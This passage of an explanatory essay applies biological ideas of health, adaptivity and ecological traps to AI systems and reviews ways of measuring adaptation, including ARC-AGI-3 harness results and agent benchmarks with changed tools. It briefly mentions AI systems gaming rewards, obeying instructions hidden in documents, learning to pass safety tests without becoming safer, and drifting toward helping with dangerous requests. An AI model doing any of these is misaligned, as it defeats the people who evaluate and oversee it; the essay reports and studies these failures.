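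Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, does report an experiment, though on simple simulated animals rather than language models. In each run, six animals searched a small world for food and company. One group always aimed for an energy level of 0.7. A second group lowered that target, at most to 0.5, when a stress signal rose because food was scarce or its members' needs went unmet. A third group also became more tolerant of stress after friendly contact. The food supply stayed constant in one world, changed gradually in another and switched abruptly in a third, and each combination of group and world ran 24 times.

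Khan reports that the animals with adjustable targets stayed viable longer than those with fixed ones. Their target could change, but they always needed an energy level above zero to survive. This makes the experiment closer to Ashby's idea than the proposal for language-model agents is. However, Khan wrote the rule that lowers the target in hard times and then tested it in worlds where food became scarce, so the result doesn't show how the animals would cope with a change the rule wasn't designed for.

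## What do philosophers of biology mean by losing the ability to adapt?

The animals in Khan's simulation could lower their energy target in hard times, but only because Khan had written a rule for it. Living organisms change their own standards without a designer. Several philosophers and biologists have described what happens when an organism loses that ability, and some researchers now apply those ideas to machines.

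### Health as more than being normal

Georges Canguilhem (1904–1995) was a French philosopher who also trained in medicine. In his best-known book, *The Normal and the Pathological*, which began as a medical dissertation in 1943, he attacked the view, common among 19th-century physiologists, that disease is an excess or deficiency in ordinary bodily function. On that view, a doctor can identify disease by comparing a patient's measurements with the average. Moya-Diez and Vagelli (2022) explain in *Georges Canguilhem on Sex Determination and the Normativity of Life* that Canguilhem instead connected health with "normativity", the activity of establishing norms, which he considered a defining trait of all living organisms.

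A norm in this sense is a settled way of functioning that suits an organism in certain surroundings. The organism needn't choose it consciously, since even a single cell does better in some conditions than in others and acts accordingly. A sick person still has a norm, but a restricted one. *Vital Norms* (Simons, 2022) describes a patient who functions normally when lying warm in bed but can't cope with noise, light or the effort of getting up. A healthy person, by contrast, is "normative, capable of following new norms of life".

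Canguilhem gives the example of a children's nurse who does her job perfectly well. She learns she has low blood pressure only when her employers take her on holiday to the mountains. Nobody has to live at high altitude, he admits, but it is better to be able to, because one day it may be unavoidable.

Being normal in one place is different from being healthy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the nurse is comfortable up to 800 metres above sea level and a colleague up to 2,500. In their town, at 200 metres, both feel well, and a doctor who only watched them work would find no difference. If the family moves to a house at 1,500 metres, only the colleague can go with them and stay well. If the colleague later spends some weeks at 3,500 metres, her body will make more red blood cells, and a blood count that would have worried a doctor in the town becomes her new norm. Canguilhem's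 idea of health includes both robustness, which here means tolerating 2,500 metres without any such change, and adaptation, which means acclimatising to 3,500.

Health also includes the ability to recover. *Georges Canguilhem, the Health-Disease Transition and the Return of Organicism* (Soto and Sonnenschein, 2023) quotes Canguilhem's remark that a healthy person is one who can become ill and then recover. On this view, a failure is not in itself a sign of poor health. A sorting machine that fails under yellow lamps but works again after an hour's recalibration is healthier than a sealed machine that works under every lamp but can never learn the customer's new standard.

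### Goldstein's patients and their small worlds

Canguilhem owed much of this to Kurt Goldstein, a German neurologist who treated soldiers with brain injuries from the First World War. In *The Organism* (1934), Goldstein reported that many of these patients managed well in a familiar routine. But when they faced a task they couldn't do, even a simple one, they could become so anxious and confused that for a while they also failed at things they could normally do. He called this a catastrophic reaction.

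The patients protected themselves by avoiding surprises. They kept their belongings in a fixed order, held to strict routines and stayed away from situations they might not master. Goldstein saw this as a way of coping. The patients could no longer meet the demands of ordinary surroundings, so they limited their surroundings to what they could manage. The better this worked, the harder their injuries were to see, because a visitor to the ward would have found them calm and tidy.

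Waymo has similarly kept its cars off roads that are likely to flood and, at times, off freeways. This is a sensible precaution, but a low number of incidents during a restriction is little evidence of how the cars would drive without it. Freeway trips resumed in June 2026, and by October cars were driving into closed lanes again. A company that reports fewer incidents should therefore also report how far it has narrowed the conditions in which its cars drive. The comparison is imperfect because Goldstein's patients narrowed their own lives, whereas Waymo's staff impose the limits on the cars and can lift them.

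Canguilhem also tied illness to experience, which is harder to apply to machines. He discussed a man who felt healthy until his sudden death and whose autopsy revealed a cancer. Soto and Sonnenschein hold that a person with a cancer but no symptoms is not unhealthy, because that person isn't experiencing illness. This view is hard to reconcile with the case of the nurse, whose tolerance was narrow before she felt anything. Sorting machines presumably feel nothing, so only the idea of a range of tolerable conditions can apply to them. Their owners need that idea because the range is already narrow before the first failure.

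### Di Paolo: registering that a limit is near

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo asked what an organism needs beyond keeping itself alive. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had defined living things by autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell, for example, continually makes the molecules and membrane it is made of.

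Di Paolo objects that self-production is all or nothing, since a cell either keeps its organisation or falls apart. It may survive many kinds of disturbance, but survival alone doesn't make one living state worse than another. A bacterium with enough sugar to live on will still swim towards more, and self-production by itself doesn't explain why more would be better.

He therefore adds another condition, adaptivity. When an adaptive system is close enough to the limits of what it can survive, it distinguishes changes that carry it towards a limit from changes that carry it away. It then acts to slow or reverse the dangerous changes before it reaches the limit.

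Two robot vacuum cleaners show the difference. The first follows a fixed route that uses 60% of its battery and happens to end at the charger, so it keeps itself running for months. Then someone lays a thick carpet, the route takes 110% of the battery, and the robot stops in the middle of the room. The second robot monitors its charge and goes straight back to the charger when the charge is below 30% and falling. It keeps running after the carpet is laid, provided the direct way back never takes more than 30% of the battery. The robot has to monitor the direction of change as well as the level, because at 25% and rising it is already on the charger and should stay there.

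The first robot is robust to any carpet that uses up less than the remaining 40%, and its record is as good as the second robot's until it meets a thicker carpet. Ashby's homeostat, the machine that reorganised itself at random, falls between the two robots because it responded to its limits, but only after crossing them.

Most deployed classifiers resemble the first robot. A sorting machine with fixed weights receives no signal that its accuracy is falling, because measuring accuracy requires the correct answers, which it doesn't get. Its confidence is a poor substitute, because a model can be confident and wrong, as the portrait models were when they misjudged blond men.

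The San Francisco power cut is a more hopeful case, because the growth of the queue for remote workers was easy to measure. A system that tracked it could have started withdrawing cars well before the waits became long.

Di Paolo held that an organism needs adaptivity as well as self-production. Neither robot makes its own parts, so on his account even the second meets only one of the two requirements.

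### Rosen: decline without a faulty part

The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen (1934–1998) studied anticipatory systems, which contain a model of themselves or their surroundings and act now on what the model predicts. In *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, Soto-Astorga and Letelier set out his conditions for such a system. Two of his conditions are that the model must run faster than the events it predicts and that its predictions must affect what the system does.

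One of Rosen's examples is a tree that sheds its leaves before winter. The tree responds to the shortening days, which are harmless in themselves, before the harmful cold arrives. This gives it more time to prepare than a regulator that must wait for an error before acting. But the preparation helps only to the extent that short days reliably predict cold weather.

Rosen thought that all such links eventually weaken. A model includes only some of the influences on the thing it represents. As the omitted influences change, its predictions become less accurate, so it can protect a system only for a limited time. In 1978 he proposed this as a general mechanism of senescence, the decline of organisms with age. Under his proposal, an organism can fail as a whole even though none of its parts has broken.

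The packing house could meet the same problem in its storeroom. Staff install a clock that opens the vents at eight every evening, because by then the outside air is usually cooler than the air inside. Then a bakery opens next door and blows warm air across the yard all night. The clock still opens the vents fully and on time, but the incoming air now warms the apples. An engineer who checked each part against its specification would find no fault, and replacing any part with an identical one would not help. A pair of thermometers would have revealed the problem, but nothing in this design compares the prediction with the result.

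Losing the ability to adapt can explain only part of ageing, because cells and tissues also accumulate damage. The idea fits software better, because weights don't wear out. Most of the frozen models that Vela and colleagues tested got worse with age even though no part of any model had deteriorated, so searching for a faulty part would have been a waste of time.

The search is still worth doing. Waymo's school-bus failures looked like a mismatch between the software and its environment, but the company traced them to a fault in its new release.

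Soto-Astorga and Letelier add recovery, which they think Rosen's account lacks. As long as an organism keeps its basic organisation, it can alter its structure until its predictions fit its surroundings again, and an observer would call this learning. Decline then has two separate causes. The world can change so that the model no longer fits it, and the system can lose the means to rebuild the model. Any frozen network is exposed to the first, while loss of plasticity is an example of the second.

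They also claim that current AI systems, including large language models, are merely reactive. They say these systems compute each state from past states and contain statistical summaries of training data, but no model that simulates events before they happen. This is hard to accept as a general claim, because Waymo's software predicts what other road users are about to do and acts on the prediction. In November 2026 the company stopped its San Francisco service before a storm arrived, and the forecasts behind such decisions come from computers that simulate the weather faster than it happens.

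Soto-Astorga and Letelier would answer that no computation can physically match its surroundings the way an organism's chemistry does, because the same computation can run on many kinds of hardware. Rosen's account of decline doesn't depend on whether they are right, because it requires only a system that acts on predictions and a world that changes.

### Adapted and adaptable

Evolutionary biologists distinguish being adapted, or well suited to present conditions, from being adaptable. Natural selection favours organisms that reproduce well now, and it can use up the variation that a population would need to adapt later.

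Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan documented this in 2018 in a population of Edith's checkerspot butterflies in a Nevada meadow. The caterpillars traditionally fed on a small native plant, but they survived better on a foreign plantain that cattle ranching brought in. Over the following decades, the butterflies evolved to prefer laying their eggs on the plantain and eventually abandoned the native plant completely.

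In 2005 the ranchers removed their cattle. Grass grew around the plantain and cooled the caterpillars, which need warmth. The population died out, and observers saw no butterflies there from 2008 to 2012. The native plant was still growing in drier patches that the grass hadn't affected, so the population could have survived if some butterflies had kept using it. In 2013 and 2014, butterflies that fed only on the native plant recolonised the meadow.

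The population's ability to evolve was intact in the decades before 2005. It adapted quickly and well, and lost its alternative in the process. Reinforcement learning can do something similar to a language model by strengthening the approach that succeeds most often and eliminating one that works only occasionally.

### Ecological traps

Singer and Parmesan call the butterflies' situation an eco-evolutionary trap. In an ordinary ecological trap, conditions change, and a cue that used to lead animals to good habitat now leads them to prefer worse habitat.

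In 2007, Bruce Robertson and Richard Hutto reported a well-supported case from Montana. The olive-sided flycatcher, a small bird, often nests in forest that fire has opened up. Selective logging also opens up forest, so a logged forest can look like a burned one to the birds. Robertson and Hutto found that the birds preferred the logged forest, but their nests there succeeded about half as often as nests in burned forest.

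The cue works much like a shortcut in machine learning. Openness was related to good nesting only because fire usually caused the openness, just as the conveyor belt's colour was related to good apples only because staff had inspected them.

A trap is worse than poor habitat in general because animals prefer it. Animals that avoid a bad place lose little from it, and animals that choose at random end up there only some of the time. Biologists who suspect a trap therefore have to measure both which option the animals prefer and how well they do in each.

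The same pair of measurements would be useful for the methods developers use to choose between models. One method in *ODP-Bench* ranked models almost perfectly on recreated ImageNet photographs but tended to rank worse models higher on tissue images. A developer who trusted the method because it worked on photographs would have done better picking a model for tissue images at random.

### Canalisation and evolvability

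In 1942 the biologist Conrad Waddington introduced the term canalisation for the way development tends to reach the same result despite differences in genes and surroundings. For example, almost all wild fruit flies have the same pattern of wing veins, although their genes differ.

This stability can conceal genetic variation. Waddington exposed fly pupae to a few hours of heat, and some grew wings without one of the usual cross-veins. He bred from those flies and repeated the treatment in each generation. After about 14 generations, a few flies lacked the vein even without heat. The genetic differences he selected had been in the population from the start but had no visible effect under ordinary conditions.

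Evolvability is a population's ability to produce useful inherited variation. Canalisation can reduce evolvability in the short term, because selection can't act on genetic differences that don't affect an organism's traits. It can also protect evolvability, because these hidden differences accumulate and become available to selection when conditions change.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that had hidden variation of this kind, which showed when the copies were tested on pixelated photographs. A developer who had kept all 50 could label a few pixelated images and switch to the copy that did best on them. But the best copy would typically score only about 5 points above the average copy, which had lost 56 points. The copies varied too little, and in the wrong respects, for any of them to handle pixelated images well.

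### An evolutionary design for learning systems

Some researchers want to build these biological ideas into AI. In *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, Erden and Faltings (2025) compare machine learning to the Modern Synthesis, the dominant 20th-century theory of evolution, which combined natural selection with genetics. They describe both as slow searches that take small steps and ignore internal structure. Biologists have since extended the Modern Synthesis with research on how organisms develop, and Erden and Faltings think AI should borrow principles from that research.

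One of these is regulation. Genes can switch other genes on or off in response to conditions, so an organism can carry alternative forms without compromising between them. If the packing house should reject apples from one orchard at 10% brown skin and apples from another at 30%, a single limit of 20% would be wrong for both. A switch that depends on the orchard lets staff use the right limit for each and revise one without affecting the other.

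Another is weak linkage, which means that parts influence each other through simple signals. Eyes could evolve partly from existing light-sensitive cells and nerve circuits because such parts were easy to recombine. Parts of neural networks are usually not easy to recombine. Erden and Faltings imagine two networks, each with a detector that finds an object and a controller that moves towards it. If the first network's controller multiplies its input by twice as much as the second's, the first network's detector will have learned to send signals half as strong as the second's. Those signals would be too weak for the second network's controller to work properly.

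They also propose that a learning system should generate new variants locally where it needs them, test them, and keep those that work, as the immune system does with cells that recognise infections. In their interpretation, an ordinary network starts with plenty of random variation, which training uses up and cannot replace. Continual backpropagation partly meets this proposal by giving a network's least useful units new random weights, although Dohare and colleagues developed it to preserve plasticity, not to imitate development.

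The comparison with the Modern Synthesis is suggestive, but Erden and Faltings overstate how rigid neural networks are when they write that networks have no mechanism for forming regulatory switches. A network that receives the orchard's name along with the photograph can learn to apply a different limit to each orchard, and many large language models already send different inputs through different parts of the network. In ordinary networks, though, nothing protects one limit while training changes the other. The paper also describes two learning systems built on its principles but refers readers elsewhere for the experiments, so it doesn't show that the designs would cope with a changing environment.

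### Fixed layers and delegated control

Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguishes organisms from machines by where adaptation happens. A computer is a stack of layers, in which a model runs on a software library, which runs on a chip. In most deployed AI only the top layers change, whereas in an animal the cells, organs and whole body all adapt. Bennett proves what he calls the Law of the Stack, that a higher layer can be adaptable only if the layers below it are adaptable enough.

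For example, a sorting machine with a black-and-white camera can never learn to judge apples by colour, however well its network learns. But the theorem doesn't show that the lower layers are what holds current AI back. A graphics chip is fixed but can run almost any program, so it restricts the model above it much less than the camera does. Bennett's argument is stronger on efficiency, since he defines intelligence by how little data and energy a system needs to adapt.

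His point about delegation applies more directly. A swarm of drones that depends on one leader fails if the leader is damaged, while drones that coordinate among themselves can continue. Waymo similarly delegated some decisions to its cars after the power cut by letting them cross dark junctions with fewer human checks.

In one account of cancer, a cell becomes isolated from the information that coordinates it with the rest of the body. Bennett also extends this account to other systems. He says his examples of drones, armies and economies are meant to build intuition, and he doesn't present them as evidence.

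### *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*

*The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (Page, 2026) is the most explicit attempt at a diagnostic scheme. Page proposes that everything that adapts, from an amoeba to a person, must carry out six basic operations, and he matches each one to a familiar failure of AI systems. He is a researcher at the University of Missouri–Kansas City and is also affiliated with the company Predaptic.

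| Operation | What it does | Failure when it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Arouse | Matches effort to demand | The same computation on easy and hard inputs |
| Orient | Selects what matters now | Distraction by irrelevant text |
| Valence | Judges what helps or harms the system | Gaming a reward that others supplied |
| Position | Keeps track of where the system is | Losing the thread of a long task |
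| Boundary | Separates self from non-self and known from unknown | Invented facts, and obeying instructions hidden in a document |
| Attune | Adjusts to experience | No learning after training, or forgetting old skills |

Page included an operation only if it is necessary for continued existence, appears in lineages that evolved separately, persists through evolution, and does not reduce to a combination of the other operations. Escape from danger does not meet the last criterion because it combines judging a threat, locating it, choosing a route and mobilising energy.

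Page presents the scheme as a working hypothesis and accepts that each failure in the table already has an engineering explanation. The scheme adds something only if it predicts what those explanations don't, and Page does make such a prediction. He argues that engineers can't produce an adaptive system by adding the operations one at a time, because improving one without the others shouldn't increase adaptive performance.

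Continual backpropagation seems to count against this. It improved only what Page calls Attune, and the networks adapted better to new tasks even though they had none of the other five in his sense. Page could reply that the result doesn't count because a network with nothing at stake isn't an adaptive system. But he doubts that any current AI system qualifies as one, so that reply would make his theory untestable on the machines it is supposed to apply to.

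His account also requires that each operation can fail while the others keep working, but elsewhere he writes that Orient without Valence is no longer Orient. These claims seem incompatible. For now, the table is a useful checklist of failures but only weak evidence that they share a cause.

### Whose norms does a machine break?

Canguilhem would probably have rejected all of these applications. In a passage that Soto and Sonnenschein quote, he wrote, "Biological pathology exists but there is no physical or chemical or mechanical pathology." His example is an animal that can no longer excrete its waste and is slowly poisoned by it. Everything in its body still follows the laws of chemistry, but the poisoning violates a norm that comes from the animal's own activity of staying alive.

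When a sorting machine rejects a brown apple that the customer would now accept, its arithmetic is also correct, but it violates a norm that belongs to the customer. The mistake does not harm the machine, so calling it sick may be only a figure of speech.

Jaeger (2023) gives a particularly strong version of this objection in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. Organisms manufacture themselves, and their most basic goal, which nobody assigned to them, is to keep doing so. He argues that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, even when a developer specifies them as loosely as finding patterns in a huge collection of text. Soto-Astorga and Letelier conclude that such systems can't even make mistakes in the full sense, because a mistake requires the system to have a norm of its own.

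Page accepts part of the objection. A thermostat that fails to hold 20°C is still a working thermostat, and its owner can change the target at any time. Page calls this kind of norm stipulated. A norm is constitutive when the system must meet it to keep operating, and Page thinks something is at stake only in that case.

The distinction is a good one, although it may be a matter of degree. A robot vacuum cleaner stops if its battery runs out, so keeping the battery charged is not just the manufacturer's goal. But the robot doesn't make its own battery and, unlike a dead bacterium, it can be restarted unharmed. A goal's outside origin can't settle the question by itself, since natural selection gave bacteria their goals. Jaeger's stronger argument is that an organism's activity produces the organism itself, which is what has the goals.

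If the objection succeeds, nobody could conclude that a model is unwell or has an interest in being repaired. But an engineer can still measure whether the model tolerates fewer conditions than it used to, or no longer learns, against a standard that someone else set. A doctor tests a knee implant in much the same way.

This suggests treating the biological concepts as tools for diagnosis. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, offer a way to judge such borrowing, though their subject is testing machine learning, not pathology. Some analogies are used to predict that two things share a further property. Others, which they call generative, supply a research strategy. A generative analogy succeeds if the research it inspires succeeds, whether or not the two things are alike in other ways. In the 1950s, the physicist George Gamow treated the relation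 between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem, which gave biologists productive methods. Lord Kelvin's attempt in the 1860s to treat atoms as vortices was unproductive.

By that test, the biological concepts have contributed little so far. Engineers tested machines under unusual conditions and looked for outdated models long before they read Canguilhem or Rosen. Di Paolo's condition and the study of ecological traps seem the most promising, because each specifies something to measure. The word "pathology" could even do harm if it leads people to look for a damaged part when, as in Rosen's account, there isn't one.

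The other main reply is to diagnose the AI system together with its setting. Ratti and Zuchowski draw on the idea that a drug counts as a treatment only at certain doses, for certain patients and in certain combinations. They argue that a machine-learning system is likewise reliable only under particular conditions, which include the people who use it. A hospital ward and its sepsis model, diagnosed together, include living people and have at least some norms of their own. The ward can also set new norms, for instance when staff decide to act on fewer alarms in a quiet month. If the staff stopped questioning the model, the ward would lose some of that ability, even if the model were unchanged.

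This depends on drawing the system's boundary widely, and it brings a difficulty that Canguilhem himself raised in a 1955 lecture contrasting organisms with societies. People may argue about how to cure a sick body, but they agree that the goal is a healthy one. They do not agree on what a good society would be, so a society has no built-in standard to return to.

A machine and the people around it are more like a society in this respect. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school, and the company refused, according to the district's police chief. Any wide definition of the system would include the cars, the company and the schoolchildren, but the district and the company disagreed about what it meant for that system to work.

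## Can the capacity to adapt be measured directly?

Once the people responsible for a system agree on what it should do, they can measure whether it recovers when conditions change. A direct test has to expose the system to a change it hasn't encountered before, give it a chance to respond, and record what resources the recovery took.

### Counting the cost of recovery

Suppose two sorting machines each grade 90% of apples correctly, and new lamps reduce both to 60%. Machine A learns from an inspector who checks every tenth apple, and its accuracy rises steadily to 90% over the next 600 apples. Machine B stays at 60%. A test right after the lamps change would give both machines the same score of 60%.

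The difference shows up in the extra errors, meaning those beyond what the machine would have made at its old accuracy:

extra errors = sum over all apples of (old accuracy − accuracy at that point)

Machine A starts 30 points below its old accuracy and ends level with it. It averages 15 points below, so it makes 0.15 × 600 = 90 extra errors. Machine B makes 0.30 × 1,000 = 300 extra errors over the first 1,000 apples, and 30 more for every hundred after that.

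The value of A's ability to adapt depends on how long the new conditions last. If the lamps changed again after 200 apples, A would have climbed only to 70% and made 50 extra errors, while B would have made 60. The total number of extra errors also doesn't show how the recovery happened. A machine that stayed at 60% for 300 apples and then jumped to 90% would make 90 extra errors too, but its owner would see no progress before the jump and might scrap the machine just before it recovered.

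The labor needed to adapt a machine matters as well as the errors it makes. Suppose machine C can't learn by itself, but staff can recalibrate it after grading 500 apples by hand. The machine sorts 50 apples in the time that grading takes.

| Over 1,000 apples | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy just after the change | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy at the end | 90% | 60% | 90% |
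| Extra errors | 90 | 300 | 15 |
| Apples graded by hand for the recovery | 60 | 0 | 500 |

C avoids 75 of A's errors but needs 440 more apples graded by hand. It is the better machine only if avoiding one error is worth grading about six more apples. That might not be so in a packing house, but the equivalent trade would almost certainly be worthwhile in an intensive-care ward.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, lets models respond and records part of the effort this takes. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to act to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

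According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize set a human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles, and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve every game, though a level's baseline leaves out anyone who failed to finish it. Because each action is a piece of experience, a model that masters a game in 40 actions has learned from less experience than one that needs 400.

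Scores rose quickly. In March, the foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reported a best score of 0.37% among frontier models, and a revision in April raised that to 0.50%. By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to the foundation's page on that model. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, which is the software that passes the game to the model and sends back its moves.

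With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit in the context.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
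| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The same model produced every score in the table. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. So a large part of the adaptation happens in the model's context, and it depends on how well the surrounding software preserves what the model has already worked out. In the Standard harness, Astra presumably had to work out again whatever it hadn't written down. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

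But good memory isn't enough by itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with much the same features switched on. TNW reports that Sol scored 7.8% on the Standard harness. If that is the score that tripled, Sol reached only about 23%, far below Astra.

Which of Astra's scores to use depends on whether the software around the model counts as part of the system. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter score is probably more useful to someone who will run Astra with OpenAI's own software.

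With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure for longer. It found that once the leading models work out how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people. These models' recovery curves would therefore look more like a sudden jump than like machine A's steady climb.

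In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a newer version was the first model to reach 100%. This adds little to the earlier 99.9%, unless the new score came from the Standard harness. The article also reported that users were complaining of faults in the model.

These games leave a lot untested. ARC Prize acknowledges that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games also test learning a new rule more than noticing that an old one has stopped working. A player in an unfamiliar game knows to explore, whereas a sorting machine under new lamps gets no obvious signal that its old rule may be wrong. A mistake in a game also wastes only actions. Astra did show one promising habit in a setup where it could run code. In a maze game with guards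 and moving patrols, it wrote a program to check its predictions against what it observed, a kind of check that the storeroom's clock-driven vents lacked.

### When an agent's tools change

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the harder case on agents that type commands into a computer. They let GPT-5.5 solve a task and had a language model identify what the solution assumed, such as permission to save files in a certain folder. They then changed the computer so that this was no longer true. The agent's instructions stayed the same, so they didn't mention the change. The team kept a changed task only if the old solution failed and a revised one worked.

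These are the success rates on the largest of three test sets, which has 140 pairs of tasks:

| | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| Average of all seven models | 84.1% | 53.4% |

GPT-5.4-mini scored highest of these three models on the original tasks and lowest on the changed ones, so a buyer who chose by the original score would have picked the model that adapted least well. The average also fell on the other two sets, from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%.

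When the researchers told the agents exactly what had changed, the agents recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working out what was different. Noticing that something had changed was a separate step, which GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each managed in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts, but Grok-4.20 did so in only 47.1%, and the weaker models more often repeated what had just failed. A language model labelled these stages, so their exact percentages may be off.

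Training for competence did much less to improve adaptation. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the changed ones. When Singh and colleagues put changed tasks into half of the training set, success on new changed tasks rose to between 27.6% and 29.5%, with no loss on the original ones. But on another test set, the same training raised success on changed tasks from 2.7% to at most 5.0%.

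The team measures adaptation by the difference between the two success rates, which can make a weak agent look more adaptable than it is. On the set with the lowest scores, Mistral-Large-3 lost two-thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini lost about two-fifths. Yet Mistral's success rate fell by only 14 points, compared with 29 for GPT-5.4-mini, because it started at just 21%. The average drop also depends on which changes the researchers chose to keep, not on how often an agent's surroundings really break. And because the researchers scored separate attempts at each task, the results don't show whether an agent would handle the same change better the second time.

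Real tools change often. Many agents connect to outside tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined the version histories of 515 MCP servers, the programs that supply such tools, and found that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version. The study then used a language model to rewrite 123 servers in the ways developers typically do, and tested 12 models on tasks that used them. Performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and by 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

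This is weaker evidence about adaptation than it looks, because the agents read up-to-date descriptions of the tools before they began and so had no old plan to abandon. Adding or modifying tools hurt performance, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference, so the new versions may simply have been harder to use. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) points to the missing test, in which a tool changes while the agent's memory and habits still fit the old version.

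Test results also depend on whether a change causes a visible error. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested agents by renaming tool fields, leaving outdated examples in the descriptions and adding irrelevant tools. An automatic checker could detect all but 2 of the 67 failures counted in the main model's final runs, and a repair step fixed failures without retraining. But *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites a finding by Kraishan that agents flag plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. A test in which every change produces an error message will therefore overstate how well agents notice change.

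### One index or several costs?

Kriuk, who holds that a system is adaptive only to the extent that it works without human-chosen settings, turns that idea into a number. Kriuk defines an adaptivity index:

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the average number of settings a person must choose for each task, and h_max is the number for a system that experts tuned by hand for that task. The last term, ρ, is performance relative to the hand-tuned system, from 0 to 1. A system that needs 5 settings where the hand-tuned one needs 50, and performs 95% as well, has an index of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

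Kriuk calls the index intentionally crude and accepts that developers could game the count by fixing a setting during training instead. The index has worse problems as a measure of recovery. Its formula omits time, so a machine that recovers after 10,000 apples can score as well as one that recovers after ten. It also omits labelled examples, which were most of the cost of machine C.

The index also omits part of Kriuk's definition, which requires an adaptive system to reconfigure itself for each task. He includes this requirement to exclude a large fixed model that already covers every task, but such a model scores a perfect 1 on the index if it needs no settings and matches the hand-tuned systems.

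*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other systems that act in the physical world, recommends judging progress by robustness, efficiency, safety and autonomy together, "with adaptation costs and operational support made explicit". In practice, that would mean reporting time, data, human supervision and risk separately, much as in the table for machines A, B and C. Separate entries make systems harder to rank than a single index does, but they seem more useful, because the choice between A and C depended on how serious an error would be, which only the buyer knows.

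### Testing a system that keeps learning

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far systems that learn in use may drift from their tested state, and retesting them automatically if they exceed that limit. It also warns that a system tested constantly may learn from the tests and become better at passing them without becoming safer.

A drift limit could also prevent useful adaptation. A sorting machine that learns the customer's new standard for brown skin on apples, as it should, has drifted from the version that inspectors approved. The limit would have to apply to particular behaviours, such as passing rotten apples, rather than to all change.

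*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) proposes testing how a system changes as it learns. Evaluators would run copies of the system through long simulated histories with different users and tasks. At intervals, they would test each copy with learning switched off, which should keep it from learning from the tests. They would then use the records to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy is likely to change.

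The proposal is mainly about unwanted change, such as a model that slowly becomes more willing to help with dangerous requests. But the same simulations could measure a model's capacity to adapt if evaluators changed the conditions partway through a history and counted the extra errors.

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles that could make the method fail. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If two copies of an AI system differ by 0.001 on some measure and the difference doubles with every session, it reaches about 1 after ten sessions. To forecast ten sessions further ahead, evaluators would have to know the starting state about a thousand times more precisely.

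The other obstacle is that a system may have several self-sustaining patterns of behaviour. If one history in 10,000 leads to a harmful pattern, a simulation of 300 histories has a 97% chance of missing it, but about 100 in a million users would encounter it.

Nobody knows how common either problem is in current systems, and Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to start collecting evidence now. They also suggest that developers should favour learning rules under which small differences shrink, and should pause or reverse learning when the forecasts become unreliable. A pause makes a system more predictable but also stops it from adapting, perhaps just when its environment has changed.

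### Critical slowing down

Ecologists can look for warning signs of a collapse before it happens by measuring how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances. A lake, for example, can absorb fertiliser for years and then abruptly turn from clear to murky. Before some collapses of this kind, recovery takes longer and longer, which is called critical slowing down. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2009) reviews the evidence, and in 2012 Dai and colleagues observed the effect in laboratory yeast populations that they were pushing towards collapse.

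The simplest mathematical version is a first-order autoregressive process, in which each deviation from normal is a fixed multiple of the last one plus a new random disturbance:

next deviation = a × present deviation + disturbance

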